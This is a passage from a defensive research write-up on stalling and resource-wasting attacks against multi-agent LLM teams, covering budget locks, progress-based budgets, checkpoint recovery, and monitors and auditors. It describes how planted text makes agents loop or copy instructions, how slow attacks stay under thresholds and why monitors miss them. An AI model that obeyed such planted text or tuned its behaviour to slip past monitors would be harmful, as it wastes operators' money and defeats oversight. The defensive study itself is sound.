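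A second experiment shows how a shared budget can fail when agents work at the same time. Three agents each had one call to make. The program estimated that each call would cost 0.031 cents, but the actual cost was 0.023 cents.

| How the agents shared the budget | Cap | Agents that ran | Total spent | Runs over the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared counter without a lock | 0.06 cents | 3 | 0.069 cents | 30 of 30 |
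| Shared counter with a lock | 0.06 cents | 1 | 0.023 cents | 0 of 30 |
| Divided into three equal parts | 0.06 cents | 0 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Divided into three equal parts | 0.1 cents | 3 | 0.069 cents | 0 of 30 |

Without a lock, all three agents checked the balance before any of them had recorded a cost. Each found enough money for its own call, but together they overspent. A lock makes the agents check the balance and reserve money one at a time. Khan set the model to give nearly the same output on each run, so the 30 runs show how the fault works but not how often it occurs.

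The third row has the opposite problem. Each agent received 0.02 cents, which was less than the estimate, so none could start and the team stayed within its cap without doing any work. An attacker might be able to stop a team this way by persuading a planner to divide its budget among too many helpers, although Khan didn't test that.

Khan wrote the program in Rust, a language whose compiler can reject code that uses a value after giving it away. Code that draws on a budget already given to another agent therefore fails to compile. This protects against programmers' mistakes, but the limit is no stronger than one enforced by an ordinary counter with a correctly written lock.

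By default, the program reserves four to six times what calls actually cost, so it can refuse work that the budget would have covered. In a live test with 40 tasks and a 5-cent cap, it completed 22, refused 18 and left about a fifth of the money unspent. The guarantee doesn't cover models whose hidden reasoning tokens are billed, because the usual cap on response length doesn't limit those tokens.

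### Letting progress release more money

A fixed budget has to be large enough for an unusually long legitimate task, so it also allows a fairly long attack. Zhang and colleagues tried to avoid this by starting with a small budget and increasing it as the agent makes progress.

Their system has four controls, which the host applies before it sends a tool's reply back to the model. These are the thresholds in the middle of three settings:

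| Control | When it stops the run |
|---|---|
| Prompt size | A prompt exceeds 20,000 tokens, or the session exceeds 50,000 |
| Growth | The prompt grows by more than 10,000 tokens between calls, or by more than 2,000 tokens and three times the size of the first prompt |
| Tool use | The agent exceeds 5 tool-using turns in a row, 3 calls in one turn or 15 calls in total |
| Cost | The run has cost more than 10 cents |

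The researchers applied the controls to recordings of 41 attacks, and all three settings stopped every attack. The growth control acted first in 40 of the 41. Without it, five of the six attack types lasted until turns 4 to 6 instead of turn 2 or 3, and cost 4 to 15 times as much. The growth control raised two false alarms in 1,050 harmless runs.

Recorded attacks can't adapt to a defence, so the researchers also built seven runs using knowledge of the thresholds. Most kept growth low enough to avoid the second control. All seven eventually reached a limit, and the most expensive cost 10.5 cents. Slow attacks can therefore get further, but they can't cost much more than the cost control allows.

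The fixed limit on tool use failed because it stopped all 60 of the harmless tasks that needed 8 to 12 steps, each at the sixth turn. A revised version, which restricted long runs only if the history was also growing abnormally, stopped none of them, but the cost control still stopped seven.

For the cost control, Zhang and colleagues tried a budget that begins at 10 cents and rises to 13 and then 16 as the agent reaches milestones. The host verifies each milestone itself and ignores any claim of progress from the model or a tool. With the other three controls switched off, Mistral Small 4 attempted the same 24 tasks under this budget and under a fixed limit of 10 cents. It succeeded in 22 tasks with the rising budget and 13 with the fixed one, which cut off nine tasks before they were complete.

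This comparison can't separate the effect of checking progress from the effect of a larger budget, because the rising budget was up to 60% larger and no test used a fixed limit of 16 cents. The average run under the rising budget cost about 11 cents, so a fixed limit of 16 cents might have done just as well on these tasks. The order of the runs also mattered. Under the fixed limit, 9 of 12 tasks succeeded when it came second but only 4 of 12 when it came first, possibly because caching made the second run cheaper.

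Progress checks are preferable because they should let an attacker waste fewer resources than a larger fixed budget would. This experiment had no attacker, so it didn't test that advantage, but it showed that the checks didn't interfere with legitimate work.

### Could an attacker fake progress?

That depends on what the host accepts as a milestone. In the experiment, the host knew the correct facts and the order in which the agent should find them, so it wouldn't have counted invented results. A host rarely has this information in real tasks.

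In the invoicing team, "the researcher has read another source" would be a poor milestone, because an attacker can supply as many sources as the agent will read. "The coder has changed a file" is little better, since a blocked coder could repeatedly add and remove the same line. Passing tests are better evidence of progress, unless the coder can edit the tests. A good milestone might be that the program converts a sample invoice into euros and its total matches one that someone at the company calculated beforehand.

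An attacker could also wait until the team has made real progress before stalling it. If the planted text takes effect only after the seventh milestone, the attack starts with the larger budget without having to fake any progress. The budget therefore needs a fixed upper limit, however much progress the team appears to make. With Zhang's schedule, faking or waiting for every milestone would gain the attacker only 6 cents of extra budget.

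Progress is hardest to verify on open-ended research, so a person may have to approve more money for it. Approval takes time but doesn't depend on anything the agent has read. Agents should be able to lower the budget they pass on but never raise it. Zhang and colleagues recommend the same rule for companies, developers and users who set limits at different levels.

Limits like these don't seem to be common in public tool software. Zhang and colleagues searched 3,830 repositories of MCP servers and connection code for signs of the four kinds of control. They found signs of at least one control in 71 repositories and of all four in none. The researchers argue that the controls belong in the host, and they mostly searched server software, so this is weak evidence about how well operators are protected.

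### The task is still unfinished

A limit caps the operator's loss, but it doesn't complete the work. An attacker who wanted to delay the euro prices succeeds whether the team stops at its limit or loops all night.

Tight limits can make denial of service easier. Suppose the researcher normally needs 8 steps. With a limit of 10, planted text has to add only three steps to prevent it from finishing. With a limit of 40, text that doubles or triples the number of steps would make the research slower and more expensive, but the planner would still get its answer. But a loop that never ends by itself would run four times as long as it would with a limit of 10. The lower limit suits an operator who mainly worries about the bill. An operator with a deadline may do better with the higher limit and an alert when a run reaches twice its usual length.

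Bubble emails an app's administrators when it terminates a workflow, but at most once a day, so one email may cover many stopped runs. If a team of agents stalls repeatedly, its operators need a count of the stops as well as a notice of the first one.

The way a run ends also affects what the rest of the team does. LangGraph's step limit raises an error, and the call that started the agent returns none of its partial work. The limits on model and tool calls can instead end the run normally and keep the results so far. According to the forum answer, however, the run then looks complete to other software. The planner could mistake the researcher's partial findings for a finished report, and the coder might then build the wrong thing. A stopped agent should therefore return a clear status along with its partial results.

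### Recovering after a stop

Before restarting the team, the operator needs to find the source of the planted text and keep the team away from it, or the team could stall the same way again. The log should show what the agent read shortly before its behaviour changed. If the operator can't identify one page, the team can exclude everything it read in that period and look for other sources.

Next, the operator has to remove copies of the text from the agents' histories, the shared chat, stored notes and any summaries. The operator should keep all the agents stopped during this cleanup so that none can pass the text on again. Deleting everything is safe but also discards legitimate work. The short lists of facts that Zhang and colleagues used in place of full tool replies could be a better starting point for a restarted team, as long as the code that makes them copies only expected values,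 such as a service's address, and no free text from the page.

Checkpoints can save more of the work. LangGraph can store a run's state after every step and resume the run later, even after the step limit has raised an error. The forum example resumes from the latest checkpoint with the limit raised from 50 to 200. That is sensible for a long, legitimate task but dangerous after an attack, because the latest checkpoint still contains the planted text. After an attack, the operator should resume from the last checkpoint before the agent opened the page and keep the original limit.

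Restarting from an earlier checkpoint can repeat actions as well as reasoning. If the reviewer had already emailed customers about the euro prices, the checkpoint would have no record of it, and the restarted team might send the announcement twice. Before resuming, someone has to compare the checkpoint with what the agents did, including files they changed, messages they sent and scripts they left running.

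## Can a monitor recognise a stalling attack?

A turn limit ends a run whether the cause is an attack or a hard job. A monitor is meant to tell the two apart, preferably before the run reaches its limit. In the invoicing team, a monitor could check individual messages, track what one agent does over time, or follow the task's whole path between agents. The wording of a message is the weakest evidence of the three.

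### Why wording gives so little away

Text that hijacks an agent often has to mention something suspicious, such as a password or a payment, but text that stalls a team can consist entirely of normal requests. For example, the reviewer may ask the tester to run the tests again, or the planner may ask everyone to pass on a changed requirement. Whether such a request is reasonable depends on how often the team has already done what it asks, so a monitor can't judge it from one message.

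Zhou and colleagues tested whether monitors could detect CORBA, the instruction that spreads by asking each agent to copy it. They had six models rate the attack text directly, then used the same models as monitors inside a team running on GPT-4o. Higher scores mean the model rated the text as more suspicious.

| Text | Judge reading the attack text | Monitor inside the team |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | about 0.005 | 0.005 |
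| CORBA | 0.004 to 0.13, average 0.05 | 0.07 to 0.23, average 0.15 |
| Baseline order to loop | 0.08 to 0.33, average 0.20 | 0.42 to 0.79, average 0.54 |

The paper treats the monitor's scores as interception rates. On that reading, the monitor caught CORBA less than 25% of the time with every model. It still did better than the judge, although the paper describes the monitor's task as harder. As judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored CORBA about the same as normal text.

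A monitor that misses most stalling messages could still catch an attack that repeats them. If it caught each copy of a message with a probability of 15%, independently of the others, it would catch at least one of ten copies 80% of the time. The real chance is probably lower, because the copies are nearly identical and a model that misses the first will probably miss the rest. False alarms also add up over a conversation. At a rate of 0.5% per message, again assuming independence, 39% of honest jobs with 100 messages would trigger at least one.

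Zhou's team also measured perplexity, which is how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of $N$ tokens, where the model gives token $x_i$ the probability $p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$ after reading the earlier ones, it is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right).$$

A simple filter can detect the optimised blocker documents that Shafran and colleagues made, because they are gibberish and so have high perplexity. CORBA is ordinary English, and its perplexity was within about 1% of that of normal text on all three models tested. Even the cruder order to loop stood out clearly on only one of them, Gemma 2, where its perplexity was 3.92, compared with 1.74 for normal text.

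### The question the monitor answers

Both CORBA tests looked for malicious or harmful content. An earlier experiment by Zhang and colleagues in *Breaking Agents* shows how much that choice matters. They asked the agent's own model to inspect an instruction before carrying it out. One version of the question asked whether the instruction was harmful or broke the usage policy, and the other asked whether it was meant to make the model malfunction. These are the shares of complete prompts, with the attack attached to a normal request, that the model flagged:

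| Purpose of the injected text | Flagged as harmful | Flagged as causing a malfunction |
|---|---|---|
| Steal data | 100% | 69.3% |
| Cause direct harm | 83.7% | 42.7% |
| Make the agent loop | 0% | 20% |
| Make it do something irrelevant | 0% | 0% |

When the model saw only the order to repeat an action, without the user's request, it never flagged the order under either question. The order may have looked odd only next to a task it would disrupt. Another possible reason is that the shorter version left out the phrase telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions, which is itself a sign of an attack. The researchers also ran the check on harmless instructions, but they don't report a false-alarm rate.

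These results come from older models. *Breaking Agents* used GPT-3.5-Turbo by default, and the CORBA judges date from 2023 to early 2025. A current model would probably recognise more of these attacks, but there is little direct evidence on stalling.

The closest newer test is the Telephone Loop, in which the agents had no separate monitor but could warn the user themselves. In Malla and Siby's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually warned the user, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely did, and the GPT models never did. In some runs, Sonnet 4.6 objected that a site was demanding identifying information just to show reviews. It was judging whether the request made sense for the task, which is more useful here than looking for harmful words. The difference between the two Claude models suggests that one model's results are of little use for predicting the next model's.

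Newer defences for whole teams mostly address other attacks. The tests in *SAIGuard* (2026) and *INFA-Guard* (2026) include prompt injection, attacks through tools and poisoned memory, but neither paper lists stalling as an attack type. The message validator in *Don't Trust Your Upstream* detected about 94% of injections of two other kinds, with false-alarm rates of 3.5% and 3.7%. That is encouraging for message checks in general, but it doesn't show that they would catch a polite request to repeat or forward something.

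### Watching what one agent does

A monitor can count repeated actions instead of analysing wording. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a programming agent whose software records a fingerprint of each tool call, made from the tool's name and arguments. The software compares the 20 most recent fingerprints and catches a stuck agent within three repetitions. The developers added this check after seeing agents get stuck on actions such as repeatedly trying to read a non-existent file.

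Such checks have worked on accidental loops. In *RADAgent* (2026), a system that runs genetics software, a check for repeated calls sent the agent a message telling it to stop and write a summary. The check fired 14 times in six sessions and ended the loop in 12 of those cases. In a simulation, an agent that ignored the message ran until it reached its call limit. An agent controlled by planted text may behave more like the simulated one, so the software should also be able to force the agent to stop.

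Repetition is also common in normal runs. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) counted a run as looping if the agent repeated an earlier tool call and got exactly the same result. On CodeGym, a set of tasks that agents solve through tool calls, the small open model Qwen3-8B looped in 29% of runs with no attacker present. The rate rose to 57.3% when the software summarised long histories to save space.

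Part of the reason is that a summary can remove the record of what the agent has done. When Chen and colleagues deleted the latest completed call from the history, the agent repeated that call in 48.8% of samples, compared with 3.3% when the record was kept. Long jobs need summaries most, so an honest agent is most likely to look stalled on those jobs.

Looping runs fail more often than others, but many succeed. With summaries in use, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 48% of its looping runs and 12% of the others. Stopping it at the first repeated call would have cut off the 52% of looping runs that went on to succeed. Qwen3-8B failed 85% of its looping runs, so the same rule would have cut off only 15% that succeeded. OpenHands, an open-source programming agent, allows more repetition and classifies an agent as stuck after the same action has produced the same result four times in a row.

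Other simple signals have less evidence to support them. *Improving LLM Reliability through Hybrid Abstention and Adaptive Detection* (2026) converts a model's new reply and its recent ones into vectors, which are lists of numbers, and compares them using the cosine of the angle between them. A cosine of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and if it exceeds 0.9, the software changes or stops the reply. The method targets repetitive output from one model, but it should detect CORBA well, because exact copies would score 1 however harmless they sound. It would be less useful against the coder, tester and reviewer if they gave a new reason for each handover. It might also flag five honest messages that all report passing tests.

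*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends treating an agent as stuck if its state hasn't changed for a set number of steps. For a team, the state could include shared files and the list of finished subtasks. This check would expose circular delegation, where agents keep adding to the log without changing any files. But it could also mistake the researcher for a stuck agent, since the researcher may read for an hour without changing a file, and an attacker could easily fake file changes. The recommendation is sensible design advice, but its effectiveness as a defence hasn't been measured.

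### A signed record of every handover

The record of the whole team can reveal a stall that no single agent's behaviour would. Laws and colleagues, whose attacks on AgentNet teams appeared earlier, built such a record in November 2026 for agents that belong to different operators. It begins with a message in which the user states the task, the agents allowed to work on it and a deadline. At step $i$, agent $A_i$ hands the task to the next agent with the message

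$$m_i = (\text{ID}, t_i, i, D, A_i, A_{i+1}, Q_c, Q_r, \mathcal{P}, H(m_{i-1})).$$

Here ID identifies the task, $t_i$ is the time, $D$ is the deadline, $Q_c$ is the work the agent has completed, $Q_r$ is the work that remains, and $\mathcal{P}$ is the list of allowed agents. $H(m_{i-1})$ is a hash of the previous message, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters that message. The sender signs each message with a private key that no other agent has. Nobody can then alter, remove or reorder an honest agent's messages without breaking a signature or a hash link.

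The receiving agent checks the signatures, the links and the user's original terms. It rejects the task if the deadline has passed, which should end a livelock even if no agent has recognised it. If the user never receives a result, the auditor collects the longest valid record and blames the last sender and the intended receiver, since one of them must have dropped the task. That conclusion assumes that delivery is reliable and that honest agents always reply in time.

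These checks take negligible time compared with the model calls. The experiments measured only the overhead and whether the auditor correctly identified the agent at fault, so it is unknown how much time or money the deadline would save.

The signatures directly exposed two of the four availability attacks, context bloat and the self-appointed coordinator, because both rewrote the user's task so that it no longer matched the signed original. An attacker could probably avoid this mismatch by putting the padding in the remaining work, which each agent is allowed to write. A refusal can also satisfy every check, as long as it reaches the user before the deadline.

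In the invoicing example, one company runs all five agents and could keep a central log instead of using signatures. Signatures matter more when operators don't trust each other's logs, or when an agent might pose as another.

### What the auditor can recognise

Livelock and weakest-link delegation follow the signing rules, so Laws and colleagues used a language model, gpt-6.1-sol, to find them. The auditor's software removes the signatures and summarises what the agent received, did, produced and passed on at each step. It adds a running hop count and the total duration. The model then names the malicious agent and gives a reason, usually within three to five seconds.

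The system identified the responsible agent in 98% of cases on average across all thirteen attacks. In the four attacks that the signatures detected, it flagged two agents, only one of which was responsible. For the nine that the model judged, the average was 97%, including 100% for livelock and 92% for weakest-link delegation.

The researchers compared three sets of instructions on seven of the attacks:

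| Attack | Find the agent that caused the wrong answer | Find the adversary, given its possible goals | The same, with a list of possible attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Livelock | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Weakest-link delegation | 30% | 92% | 92% |
| Average of seven attacks | 64% | 96% | 97% |

The auditor could easily attribute a livelock even with the general question. It had more difficulty with weakest-link delegation, perhaps because most of those runs had no wrong answer to explain. Telling the auditor that an adversary might want to waste time or money was enough for it to recognise the pattern, which fits the results from *Breaking Agents*.

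However, these figures don't show that the auditor can tell whether an attack has happened. Its instructions state that exactly one agent is an adversary, and that it must name one even if none looks malicious. In a team of four, random guessing would be right at least a quarter of the time. If an operator used the same instructions on every job, the auditor would accuse an innocent agent in every honest run. Laws and colleagues intend it for cases where the user already suspects a problem, and they report no false-alarm rate.

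Assuming a single attacker also works poorly for some stalls. If CORBA had blocked four of the five agents in the invoicing team, all four would be sending the same text. The record should show which agent sent it first, but the auditor would still have to choose one agent to blame. Blaming the researcher would leave the poisoned page in place.

### False alarms on long jobs

An alarm that triggers the auditor therefore has to be fairly accurate. *OTora* argues that tight thresholds interrupt difficult but legitimate jobs, while loose ones miss attacks that waste resources slowly. The paper doesn't measure this trade-off, but a simple model based on the AgentNet figures gives an idea of its size.

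Suppose each agent that receives an ordinary job has a 1/3 probability of finishing it. The average job would then take three hops, close to the 2.91 that Laws and colleagues measured. An alarm that goes off after six hops would interrupt $(2/3)^6$, or 8.8%, of ordinary jobs. Raising the threshold to twelve hops would cut this to 0.8%. The livelocks averaged about 36 hops, so the alarm would still go off a third of the way through a typical one, but it would usually miss context bloat, which averaged only about four hops.

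If one honest job in ten were long, averaging 20 hops, then under the same model 54% of the long jobs would go past twelve hops, and the overall false-alarm rate would rise to about 6%. In 1,000 honest jobs, that means 61 false alarms, 54 of them from the long jobs. If one more job were under attack and also set off the alarm, the auditor would name a culprit 62 times and be right at most once.

Comparing each job with earlier jobs of the same type and combining signals would both help. For example, a high hop count is more suspicious if the shared files haven't changed. The auditor also needs to be able to answer that no agent is malicious, and it needs to be tested on honest runs that are long, repetitive or badly planned.

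Measured false-alarm rates vary widely. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites monitors that check recorded runs against formal rules and fire on 29.3% of harmless runs. The prompt-growth control in *Persistent Billable State* almost never fired on harmless runs. The monitors were used for different purposes, so these rates don't show which is better, but the second result shows that a simple measure can be precise on at least some workloads.

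A monitor that reads the team's messages also reads any text the attacker has written. In June 2026, *From Shield to Target* found that safety monitors can be overloaded. Hop counts and deadlines don't depend on reading that text, so they can keep working when the monitor is busy or down.
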